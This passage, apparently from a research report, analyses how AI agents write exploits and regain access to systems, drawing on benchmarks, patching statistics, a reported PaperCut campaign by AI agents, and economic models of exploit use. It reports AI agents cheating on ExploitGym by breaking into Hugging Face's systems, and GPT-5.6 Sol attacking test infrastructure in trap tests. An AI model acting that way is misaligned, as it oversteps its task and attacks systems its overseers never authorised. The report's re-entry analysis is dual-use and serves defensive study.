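A smaller test by Cheng and colleagues does report how many targets were attempted. It used 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The agent had to find the flaw itself and steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with up to eight tries at each. Smart contracts are usually short, and anyone can copy one and practise on it, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on a firewall whose software the attacker has never seen.

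*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) falls between the first two tasks. It contains 898 real flaws, all now patched, in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch, and has one two-hour attempt. With standard software defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

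A successful attempt took Mythos Preview 55 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 50 minutes. When failed attempts are included, each working GPT-5.5 exploit took nearly nine hours of agent time and cost about $260.

Mythos Preview got in through a flaw other than the assigned one in 69 further cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Occasionally it judged the assigned flaw worthless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that agents can discover flaws independently, though they concede that an agent may already know about flaws in old versions of software.

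When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the software defences switched on, Mythos Preview's count fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. Real systems usually run with such defences, so a success rate of about 5% is a better guide than 17% to what Mythos Preview could do in a single two-hour attempt. Given six hours per task, Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped improving after the first half hour. All the models and runs together solved 239 tasks. The other 659 went unsolved, and some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit.

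noze reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, more than twice Mythos Preview's score, although OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts. Such scores also deserve some suspicion because agents cheat. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving ExploitGym tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then set traps around the hardest tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

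For previously unknown flaws, OpenAI relies partly on assessments led by human experts. Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. It also found and exploited two unknown V8 flaws during the benchmark. OpenAI does not report the hours or dollar costs of this work, or make clear how much the experts contributed.

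Irregular, an outside firm, reported more limited results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and neither has published enough detail to compare. For now, only OpenAI's own account supports the claim that Astra can break into well-defended systems at will.

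The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a more thorough independent check of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which an agent has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve exercises at that level before April 2025. The result supports Anthropic's general picture of the model but doesn't confirm any particular exploit.

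### Through a whole network

An attacker returning to an organisation may need to move from a web server to the machine they are after. AISI tests AI agents on this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the agent must steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which include stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

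In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With ten attempts per model, a difference of one success is not meaningful. The doubling of Mythos Preview's score is slightly stronger evidence of improvement, and it came without a new model release.

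AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, and expects that a higher limit would produce more successes. Models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the ranges as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

The agent starts inside the network, so the ranges don't test breaking in, the step that re-entry depends on. They also have no human defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, whereas detection on a real system ends an intruder's access. The one result on avoiding detection comes from Irregular's evasion challenges, where Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at exploitation. If that pattern lasts, AI would shorten the time attackers need to regain access much faster than it lengthens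 the time they can keep it.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| React and Drupal demonstrations | A patch and a private test copy | None beyond the software's own |
| Xiao and colleagues | A patch, and the software before and after it | Windows' own protections; Firefox's engine without the rest of the browser |
| ExploitBench | A patch and a vulnerable copy | V8's built-in protections |
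| ExploitGym | A description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Off in the main runs, on in the repeat |
| Carlini and colleagues, unreported flaws | Source code | Software protections on, nobody watching |
| AISI's ranges | Access to the network | None |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | An entry point to the network | An AI defender in half of the comparison |

The last row describes the only study with an active opponent. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an attacking AI agent against undefended practice networks. It finished one in 77 minutes and took full control in professional exercises with more than 20 machines. They then added a second AI agent that tightened settings, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack.

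In two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best arrangement of defenders cut the attacker's captures from every target to none within the one-hour limit. In an exercise built for military intelligence, the attacker's captures fell from all 16 machines to none. An exercise modelled on a business was harder to defend. The attacker moved about three times more slowly but still took roughly six of the 13 machines, compared with 11 when there was no defender. A defender with the same underlying model can therefore sometimes stop an attacker completely, and the results on AISI's undefended ranges are probably a poor guide to attacks on an organisation that monitors its network.

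The business exercise also produced something close to a failed cleanup. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times sooner than the stronger defender had and, unlike the stronger one, removed the attacker's malicious software. But it didn't change the passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker ended up with 11 of the 13 machines, as if nobody had been defending. This fits CISA's experience with the Pulse Secure break-ins, where intruders still had working passwords after their victims had patched. However, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measure success by the number of machines captured, which doesn't show whether the attacker lost a machine and took it back.

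ExploitGym lets an agent reset its target to a clean copy at any time. But each copy has the same flaw, and no owner is looking for the agent.

None of these studies was designed to evict an agent and time its return, and no such experiment appears to have been published. The experiment would have to let the agent break in, evict it, and let the defender use what the defender had learned to clean up. Timing several rounds would show how long a return takes and whether each one is harder than the last. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which could host such an experiment.

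## Field data on how fast flaws are attacked and how fast they are patched

A quickly written exploit helps an evicted intruder only if the owner hasn't yet installed the patch. Several security firms publish figures on how soon attackers use new flaws and how long owners take to fix them. These figures measure different things, and none measures re-entry directly.

### When attacks begin

Mandiant put the average time to exploit at 63 days for flaws attacked in 2018 and 2019. For 2025, Kutscher estimates a mean of minus 7 days, meaning the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

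Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, counts the days between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. In 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the number of newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 to 146. CISA lists a flaw only after someone has attacked it, so the median time to the first attack must be under five days.

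These figures show that attackers have become faster, but not how long an evicted intruder will have to wait to get back in. Time to exploit covers only flaws that somebody attacked. If 100 flaws become public and attackers exploit five of them, each within a day, the time to exploit is one day, even though nobody attacked the other 95. An intruder who wants to return through one particular product has to take all 100 into account.

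The average also mixes zero-days with n-days. Suppose attackers use eight flaws in a year, seven of them three days after the patch and one 77 days before it. The mean is minus 7 days, but an owner who always patches within two days would have been safe from seven of the eight. Mandiant's figure for 2025 could therefore be accurate whether fast patching still works against most attacks or rarely does.

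Time to exploitation is also measured to the first attack anywhere, by anyone, so it can be of little use to a particular victim. For example, the PHP2Shell vulnerability became public in October 2026, and Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, said at a conference in Dublin that the first reports of attempted exploitation came 19 minutes after disclosure. But Infosecurity Magazine (2026) adds that Amazon had detected an attempt four days before disclosure. At least one attacker apparently had an exploit before the flaw was public, and the attempts 19 minutes after disclosure may have come from different people. These reports are also of attempted exploitation, which does not necessarily lead to a break-in.

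O'Brien relies on the Zero Day Clock, a live dashboard that estimates the average time from a flaw's disclosure to confirmed exploitation. Its estimate fell from one week in 2025 to one day in 2026, and its forecast for 2027 is one minute. He concludes that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI".

The Clock's estimates point in the same direction as Mandiant's and Rapid7's, but its numbers are much less reliable. For 2025 the Clock's average is plus 7 days and Mandiant's is minus 7. Part of the gap may arise because the Clock starts at disclosure and Mandiant at the patch, and the two may also treat zero-days differently. The Clock's forecast of one minute is weaker still, because going from a day to a minute is a 1,440-fold drop, while going from a week to a day is a sevenfold drop. An average that includes zero-days could also reach one minute without anybody writing exploits faster,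 if more attackers already had an exploit when the flaw became public. Faster patching would not stop those attackers, but it would still help against the rest.

### How long owners take

The most widely quoted figures on patching come from the telecoms company Verizon's yearly data breach report. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to CPO Magazine, and draws on more than 13,000 organisations. According to a passage quoted by Eclypsium, the median time to fully resolve flaws in CISA's catalogue rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations completely fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

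AI is probably not the reason. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. But CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had about 50% more catalogue flaws to patch than the year before, when it had 11.

The security firm Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Qualys's own account of them, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), gives a median of 9 days between a scan detecting a flaw and the owner closing it, which is no worse than before. Most of the gap between 9 days and 43 probably comes from different definitions of when patching is finished. A company with 200 affected servers might patch most of them in the first week and the last one after six weeks.

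The 9-day figure roughly applies to an intruder who wants to re-enter one particular machine, while an intruder who would accept any machine in the organisation can keep trying until the owner patches the last one.

Abbasi also tracks what share of flaws remains open after CISA lists them, counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case. After 28 days, 35% were still open in 2025, up from 27% the year before, and about 9%, or roughly 47 million cases, stayed open with no prospect of a fix. The total grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million cases over four years, so owners fell behind even though they closed more than ever.

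Verizon's analysts suggest that these curves may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that relies on people to assess flaws, schedule downtime and approve changes. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in this idea, but four years of records with little lasting improvement support it.

Attackers' interest in a flaw fades faster than organisations patch it. The blog jcmunera.pages.dev cites another Verizon finding, that a catalogue flaw's likelihood of being exploited again drops by roughly half at 30 days. Opportunistic attackers have good reason to move on to newer flaws, but an intruder trying to regain access to one organisation does not. If that organisation is slow to patch, an exploit that others have abandoned would work just as well.

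### Both delays at one owner

Take the owner from the previous section, with one product on the internet and a serious new flaw in it every 30 days on average. The intruder's AI can exploit 40% of those flaws. If the owner patches P days after disclosure and the AI needs E days to write the exploit, each exploitable flaw gives the intruder P − E days in which to use it. If flaws arrive at random, the chance that at least one usable flaw is open at any given moment is

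1 − e^(−0.4 × (P − E) / 30)

With ten such products, the exponent is ten times as large.

| Owner patches after | One product, exploit takes 5 days | One product, exploit takes an hour | Ten products, exploit takes 5 days | Ten products, exploit takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 40% | 44% | 99% | over 99% |
| 14 days | 11% | 17% | 70% | 84% |
| 9 days | 5% | 11% | 41% | 70% |
| 3 days | 0% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

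Writing exploits quickly matters most against owners who patch quickly. If an owner takes three days to patch, an intruder who needs five days to write an exploit never gets back in through an n-day, while one who needs an hour and has ten products to choose from finds an opening a third of the time. The difference in speed hardly matters when the owner takes 43 days.

The table gives long-run averages. Right after a cleanup that installed every available patch, the chance is zero, and it climbs to the table's level over the next P days. The table leaves out zero-days and stolen passwords, which would help the intruder, and any monitoring the owner added after the eviction, which would hinder them.

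### CSET's model of the race

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked out the same race for all machines at once, before language models could write useful exploits. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, ask what share of machines an attacker could break into t days after a flaw becomes public. A machine is open to attack when it lacks the patch and an exploit exists, so the model multiplies two quantities:

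exploitable share = share of machines without the patch × chance that an exploit exists

Lohn and Jackson take their estimate of the chance that an exploit exists from a study of a public exploit archive. The chance after t days is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t), which is 13% after one day, 51% after 50 days and 79% after a year. Data from a private exploit developer fit nearly the same curve once adjusted for flaws that the developer chose not to exploit.

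The share of machines without the patch depends on how long the software's maker takes to write it and then how long owners take to install it. Makers have a patch ready at disclosure for 78% of flaws. For the other 22%, in the model, the chance that the maker is still working on the patch after t days is e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57), or about 49% after 10 days and 17% after 50. Once a patch is available, the share of machines still without it after t days is e^(−t/144), so half have it after about 100 days.

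Put together, the exploitable share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. The peak comes late because exploits are slow to appear. Lohn and Jackson then shorten one delay or another to see which matters most. Working through their equations gives these shares:

| Change to the model | Exploitable after 10 days | Exploitable after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (delays from past data) | 29% | 37% |
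| Makers write patches instantly | 28% | 31% |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 27% | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 98% | 60% |
| Makers and attackers both write instantly | 93% | 50% |
| Attackers write instantly, owners install five times faster | 89% | 15% |

Writing patches faster barely helps, because owners spend far more time installing patches than makers spend writing them. Faster installation cuts the share exposed at day 100 from 37% to 10%. In a policy brief accompanying the paper, Lohn and Jackson call this a 400 percent decrease. A share can't fall by more than 100 percent, so they presumably mean that exposure falls to about a quarter.

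This is a strong argument for spending on patch installation, as CSET's researchers conclude, but faster patching helps less against an intruder who wants to get back in quickly. When attackers write exploits instantly, more machines are exploitable for about the first 50 days than in the original model, even if owners install patches five times faster. The number falls below the original model's only after that, when a fast intruder has already used the flaw.

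Some of the inputs are also old, such as the figure of 100 days to patch half of all machines, which comes from a 2015 study. If Abbasi's figure of 35% still open after 28 days followed the same kind of curve, the 144 in the equation would shrink to about 27, which is roughly the fivefold improvement that Lohn and Jackson imagined. The comparison is loose, because Abbasi counts from CISA's listing and covers only flaws known to be under attack, which owners patch first. But it suggests that for the most dangerous flaws, owners who use scanning tools may already be near the last row of the table. The model is also too optimistic about the slowest owners, because its curve falls towards zero while about 9% of Abbasi's cases never seem to close.

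Lohn and Jackson assume that the delays are independent and concede that the flaws quickest to exploit may also be the quickest to patch. They present the model as a way to make assumptions explicit and warn against reading its output as a forecast. The model leaves out the time attackers need to use an exploit on many targets. They consider this time short, as it was in an attack in August 2026.

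### PaperCut

PaperCut is print-management software that many schools and offices run on their own servers. On 27 August 2026, the company published an advisory about two flaws that let an outsider run code on those servers. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that PaperCut confirmed attacks and issued emergency patches in late August.

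GreyNoise (2026), a firm that watches internet attacks through a network of decoy systems, reconstructed what another, probably Russian-speaking attacker did next. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker created a workspace and downloaded the advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. About 70 minutes later, the AI was comparing the two versions and developing exploits. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, the attacker ran code on a real server in Australia. By 21:00, the attacker controlled that victim's domain, the system that manages accounts and machines across a Windows network.

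The attacker launched the main campaign the next morning with hundreds of AI agents, which ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but at least 20 of the installations were in those countries.

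The four hours match the laboratory results for turning a patch into an exploit, this time against real targets. But the victims had already had four days to patch when the attacker started work, so an owner who installed the emergency patch within three days would have escaped this attacker. Because others had attacked PaperCut earlier, this campaign would not have changed the recorded time to exploit for either flaw, even though it compromised hundreds of organisations.

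The agents had much less success once they were inside. They collected credentials from 280 installations but took control of the domain at only 12 organisations, or about 3%. GreyNoise adds that the attacker did not follow up on every victim straight away, so the agents could probably have exceeded 3%. Successful takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. At one target, Cloudflare's web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before they reach the server, stopped the attack.

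This attacker could get a new exploit in four hours but still set up persistent access. GreyNoise found a tunnelling program that the attacker placed on machines to keep access, and a new account made to look like an ordinary administrator's. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, by the security firm Hunt.io, describes what may be the same operation and reports a persistence tool and a second way to run code on PaperCut servers. Persistence took little effort, since the tunnelling program is publicly available, and GreyNoise thinks the attacker may have been collecting access to hand over to others, who would want it to last.

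Owners who patched PaperCut but did not change the stolen credentials would also have left the attacker a way back in, as the Pulse Secure victims did.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes an attacker's working files, which the firm recovered. They show an AI-assisted process that analysed failed attacks, changed the code and went back over the targets in repeated waves. The attacker was retrying servers that had resisted, not returning after an eviction, but the process for returning would look much the same.

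GreyNoise had also been tracking the campaign's main machine since early July, when it was attacking devices from five other manufacturers. The same address was still running attacks nearly two months later. An attacker's machine can evidently keep operating for a long time while a security firm watches it, at least if nobody with the power to shut it down does so.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described another system built for the same job, which it had found on an exposed server, so the PaperCut case may not be just one attacker's unusual week. The attackers called the system exploit_agent. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that they had set up its several AI agents to compare code from before and after security patches, look for vulnerabilities, prepare exploits and carry out steps of an attack without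 a person approving each one. The server also held data stolen from victims.

Google's find shows that some attackers routinely automate the comparison of patches, so they don't have to decide each time whether a new patch is worth the effort. It does not show that all the exploits worked, or that the agents ran every stage of each intrusion. If routine automated comparison becomes common, the delay between a patch and the first attack will depend less on whether someone is interested. In the PaperCut case, most of the delay came before the attacker took an interest, since the attacker started four days after the advisory and then needed only four hours.

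### What makes owners faster

Automatic updates avoid the delays that people add to patching. Lohn and Jackson credit them, along with cloud services that the provider patches itself, for part of the improvement in patch adoption over the years. Many organisations won't use automatic updates on important systems, because a faulty update can stop a system just as an attack can, and some systems cannot go offline to be updated. Better tools for testing patches might therefore speed up adoption as much as better tools for installing them. Even automatic updates can't close a gap like Firefox's, where the fix is public before the update ships.

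An owner can also block attacks on a flaw before patching it. PaperCut urged customers to cut off public access to the server, which would have stopped the campaign without a patch. Filters like Cloudflare's can block an exploit while the server stays online, though an attacker may find a version that gets past them. O'Brien advises organisations to measure the time they take to mitigate a flaw instead of the time they take to patch it, and to limit in advance what any program or account can do. Eurasia Review suggests deciding beforehand who may order an emergency restriction, so that no meeting is needed during an attack.

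These measures still need someone to act. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure. According to Symantec's reading of the institute's assessment, detection took 19 minutes, but the response began 19 hours later and containment took another nine hours. If every eviction took 28 hours, an intruder that could return within an hour would control the system most of the time.

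On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to shorten patching delays at US federal civilian agencies, citing attackers' use of AI as one reason for urgency. The old rule gave agencies two weeks to patch most flaws in the catalogue. The new one sets deadlines according to whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful attack gives total or partial control.

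Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) summarises the deadlines:

| Deadline | Example of what falls under it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | A catalogue flaw that gives total control |
| 3 days | An automatable flaw outside the catalogue that gives total control of an exposed system |
| 14 days | Most other catalogue flaws |
| 60 days | An automatable flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed system |
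| Next system upgrade | A flaw that meets none of the four criteria |

At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of cases fell in the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The directive's main assumption is that agencies can patch a few flaws in three days if they stop hurrying over the rest. The check for intruders matters more for re-entry than the deadline, because the check might find an implant or a stolen password before the owner declares the system clean.

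The PaperCut flaws would have belonged in the three-day group because they let automated attackers take over servers on the public internet. A deadline counted from the advisory would have passed on 30 August, a day before GreyNoise's attacker began. An attacker who started on the day of the advisory would have beaten that deadline by more than two days. In the table of odds above, an owner who has ten exposed products and patches in three days is still open a third of the time to an attacker who can write an exploit in an hour.

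There are no results yet because agencies have until about December 2026 to meet the full deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, will make matching rules mandatory from 7 December. Tenable, which sells tools for this work, expects private companies to follow voluntarily, as many did with CISA's catalogue.

### Systems that stay slow

Firewalls, remote-login devices and other equipment at the edge of a network are exposed to outsiders and are among the slowest to get patches. Tenable (2025) found that owners often took months to fix flaws in them. These devices accounted for 22% of the breaches through known flaws in Verizon's 2025 report, compared with 3% a year earlier. Kutscher adds that they have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so an owner may not be able to tell whether an intruder is there. Intruders can therefore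 easily hide implants in these devices as well as re-enter them, which may be part of the reason attackers with working exploits have gone on using implants.

Industrial equipment has a different problem, because an update can interrupt the process it controls. In October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of about 700 French supermarkets, and a further wave in early November reached more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries. Nobody has confirmed how they got in, and there is no public evidence that they used AI. France's incident-response agency told operators to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet, which is much quicker than replacing the software on each controller.

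Small organisations patch slowly because they lack staff. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 PaperCut installations. GreyNoise attributes this share to PaperCut's customer base, not to deliberate targeting. In one of these installations, at an American high school, the agents went from first access to control of the domain in seven minutes. A school with one administrator will rarely patch in three days, and a misaligned AI that only wanted a large number of machines could keep finding organisations like this for years. A patch for Log4Shell, a flaw in very common logging software, was ready when the flaw became public in December 2021, but four months later Lohn and Jackson still described the internet as littered with vulnerable systems.

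## Whether new exploits run out, and what each use costs the attacker

Owners who patch slowly let an intruder return through publicly known flaws. Against an owner who patches quickly, the intruder needs exploits for flaws that have no patch yet, and each use risks revealing the exploit and getting the flaw fixed. An intruder can therefore rely on re-entry for years against such an owner only if each exploit lasts for many uses or if it finds new exploits as fast as it loses old ones.

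### Using an exploit or saving it

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker who holds one exploit, or a set that works together, and decides each year whether to use it. The stakes, meaning the value of a success, vary from year to year. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how likely each level is in future years, but not when the stakes will be high.

An exploit's stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its shelf life, P, is the same chance if the attacker holds it back. (Axelrod and Iliev call P "persistence", but they don't mean an intruder's persistence on a machine.) Both probabilities depend on the target as well as the exploit, since a careless owner notices less and patches later.

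The attacker picks a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that they reach it in a given year, G the average stakes when they do, and w a discount factor, which makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now. The exploit's value V then satisfies

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

In a year when the attacker uses the exploit, it gains G and still has the exploit next year with probability S. In a year when it waits, it gains nothing and still has the exploit with probability P. Solving for V gives

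V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by rolling a fair die to set each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, with w at 0.9. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, an exploit is worth 2.94 to an attacker who waits for a 6 and 5.47 to one who uses it every year. The best policy is to use it whenever the stakes are 3 or higher, which makes it worth 5.77.

Using the exploit lowers the chance of still having it next year from P to S, so the equation implies that the attacker should use it only when the stakes exceed w(P − S)V. In this example the threshold is 2.1, so a roll of 3 is high enough. A longer shelf life raises the threshold because the attacker can wait with less risk of losing the exploit, and better stealth lowers it because each use is less likely to expose the exploit.

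Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, depended on four zero-days, so its shelf life was probably short, but it avoided detection for 17 months. Under the model, an attacker should use such a weapon early, as Stuxnet's attackers apparently did. The case illustrates the model more than it tests it, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the weapon's shelf life and stealth after the event.

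For re-entry, how the stakes vary over time matters most. If they never change, the best policy is to use the exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible. That is roughly the position of an intruder who wants steady control of many machines, but not of one preparing for a single decisive day. The attacker in the example should use the exploit in two-thirds of all years when the six possible stakes are 1 to 6, but in only half when they are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

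### What changes when exploits are cheap

The rule above assumes that a burned exploit cannot be replaced. If the attacker can replace it at a cost c lower than V, the attacker loses only c when it is burned, and the rule is then to use the exploit whenever the stakes exceed w(P − S)c.

Axelrod and Iliev cite reports from 2012 and 2013 that the most valuable zero-days sold for over $100,000. With the same S, P and w, an attacker who would have to pay $100,000 for a replacement should save the exploit for occasions worth more than $36,000. The Windows exploits in Anthropic's tests cost about $2,000 each, and at that replacement price the threshold falls to $720. Those exploits targeted flaws with published patches and required an account on the machine, so they are not equivalent to the zero-days that sold for $100,000, but a fiftyfold fall in price lowers the threshold fiftyfold from any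 starting price.

Browser makers used to rely on exploits being expensive. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the industry never expected to eliminate exploits, and aimed instead to make them so expensive that even attackers with nearly unlimited budgets would hesitate to use one up on a casual target.

When flaws are easier to find, each exploit also tends to stop working sooner, because other people are more likely to find the same flaw and report it. Axelrod and Iliev expected that more searching would lead attackers to use their exploits sooner and on less important targets, and would also lower the price of exploits. In their example, using an exploit halves its chance of still working in the next period, and the stakes range from 1 to 6. An attacker whose exploit has a 0.9 chance of surviving unused should wait until the stakes reach 3. If that chance falls to 0.4,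 the attacker should use the exploit whatever the stakes.

Attackers therefore have less reason to save exploits, because a burned one is easy to replace and a saved one may stop working. Owners of ordinary systems should expect more attempts, though attackers will have fewer exploits in reserve for a crisis. Exploits for the best-defended systems may stay expensive, so attackers would still have reason to save those.

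### A budget for coming back

The number of new exploits an intruder needs each year is

new exploits = targets × cleanups per year ÷ uses per exploit

Suppose an intruder wants to stay in 500 organisations, each of which evicts it once a month. It has to re-enter 6,000 times a year. If each exploit allows 200 re-entries before it stops working, the intruder needs 30 new ones a year.

| Change to the example | Re-entries a year | New exploits a year |
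|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 30 |
| 50 targets | 600 | 3 |
| 5,000 targets | 60,000 | 300 |
| Cleanup every three months | 2,000 | 10 |
| Cleanup every week | 26,000 | 130 |
| Cleanup every day | 182,500 | 913 |
| 2,000 uses per exploit | 6,000 | 3 |
| 20 uses per exploit | 6,000 | 300 |
| One use per exploit | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The number of uses per exploit is the hardest of these to estimate. Two hundred uses correspond to a 1 in 200 chance that any single use burns the exploit. Axelrod and Iliev mention much longer runs, giving 312 days as the average duration of a zero-day attack and saying that the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months undetected. In the example, an exploit that lasted 312 days would allow about 5,100 re-entries, and the intruder would need little more than one exploit a year.

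Those victims did not know they were being attacked, whereas the owners in the example have all recently removed the intruder. One owner who records the attack and sends it to the software's maker can make the exploit useless against all 500. If that happened in one of every 20 re-entries, the intruder would need 300 exploits a year.

Cleaning a machine doesn't by itself stop an exploit from working, as in the earlier example where the owner resets the machine to the same software every day. If that owner also studied the attacks, the intruder might lose an exploit in the first week.

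Slow patching helps the intruder, because a burned exploit still works wherever owners haven't installed the fix. If 35% of the 500 organisations are still vulnerable a month later, as in the Qualys data for flaws under attack, the exploit allows another 175 re-entries. That brings the total to about 375 per exploit, so the intruder needs 16 exploits a year instead of 30. The extra entries count as re-entry by leftovers, since a fix was available.

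The budget also doesn't show how many flaws each exploit needs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together to compromise Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a restricted process. If each re-entry needs a chain of three, 30 exploits take 90 flaws. A chain is also likely to stop working sooner than any one of its flaws, because it needs all of them. If three flaws each have an independent 90% chance of lasting the year, the chance that all three last is about 73%.

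An exploit also works on only one product, or a few that share code. If the 500 organisations use ten different remote-login products, the intruder may still need only 30 exploits a year, but it must always have a working one for each product. Whenever it lacks one, it loses a tenth of its targets as they clean up.

At $2,000 each, 30 exploits cost $60,000 a year, or $10 per re-entry. At $100,000 each, they cost $3 million, or $500 per re-entry. If each of the 6,000 yearly re-entries used up an exploit, the cost would be $12 million a year at the lower price and $600 million at the higher one. An attacker with cheap exploits can therefore afford to be noticed far more often than one who pays the old prices, if it can find enough flaws.

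Finding enough new exploits used to be a serious obstacle. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, analysed 207 exploits that a private research group, referred to as BUSBY, gathered between 2002 and 2016. BUSBY found 29 of the underlying flaws in 2010, its best year, so the budget of 30 a year is roughly a professional team's record output. Many of BUSBY's exploits also would not have let an outsider into a machine.

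Writing the exploits was less of an obstacle. Once BUSBY had an exploitable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to finish a working exploit. At that pace, 30 exploits take 660 days of work, which two full-time developers could do in a year. An AI that turns known flaws into exploits within hours saves the attacker those two salaries. Whether it can also find the flaws depends on how many exist.

### The old argument about whether flaws run out

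In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that software may contain so many flaws that finding and fixing them barely reduces the number left for attackers, while each published fix reveals a flaw they can use against anyone who hasn't patched. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined successive versions of OpenBSD and found that reports of flaws in its oldest code slowly became rarer.

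Ablon and Bogart's data allowed a different kind of test, because BUSBY had kept its exploits secret. Outsiders mostly didn't find the same flaws, which suggests that the supply of flaws was not small. In a typical year, they found and disclosed about 5.7% of BUSBY's flaws, and over 14 years they found 40%. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after BUSBY first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

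An average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% of exploits die each year, which doesn't fit neatly with the 5.7% figure. The 5.7% is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, and Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life from a subset of 127 exploits. Either figure means that an attacker could once keep a flaw for years without much risk that someone else would disclose it.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and perhaps unusual, and that it measures how often flaws became public rather than how often rival spies secretly found them. The second objection matters when deciding whether a government should keep its flaws secret, but it matters little for re-entry, because an exploit still works when a rival also holds it in secret.

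The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers happened to rewrite the code around the flaw. Less often, another researcher discovered the flaw. None of the developers believed that a customer had exposed an exploit by using it, although customers rarely told them. An intruder that re-enters the same organisations every month probably uses exploits much more heavily than those customers did, so its exploits would not last as long.

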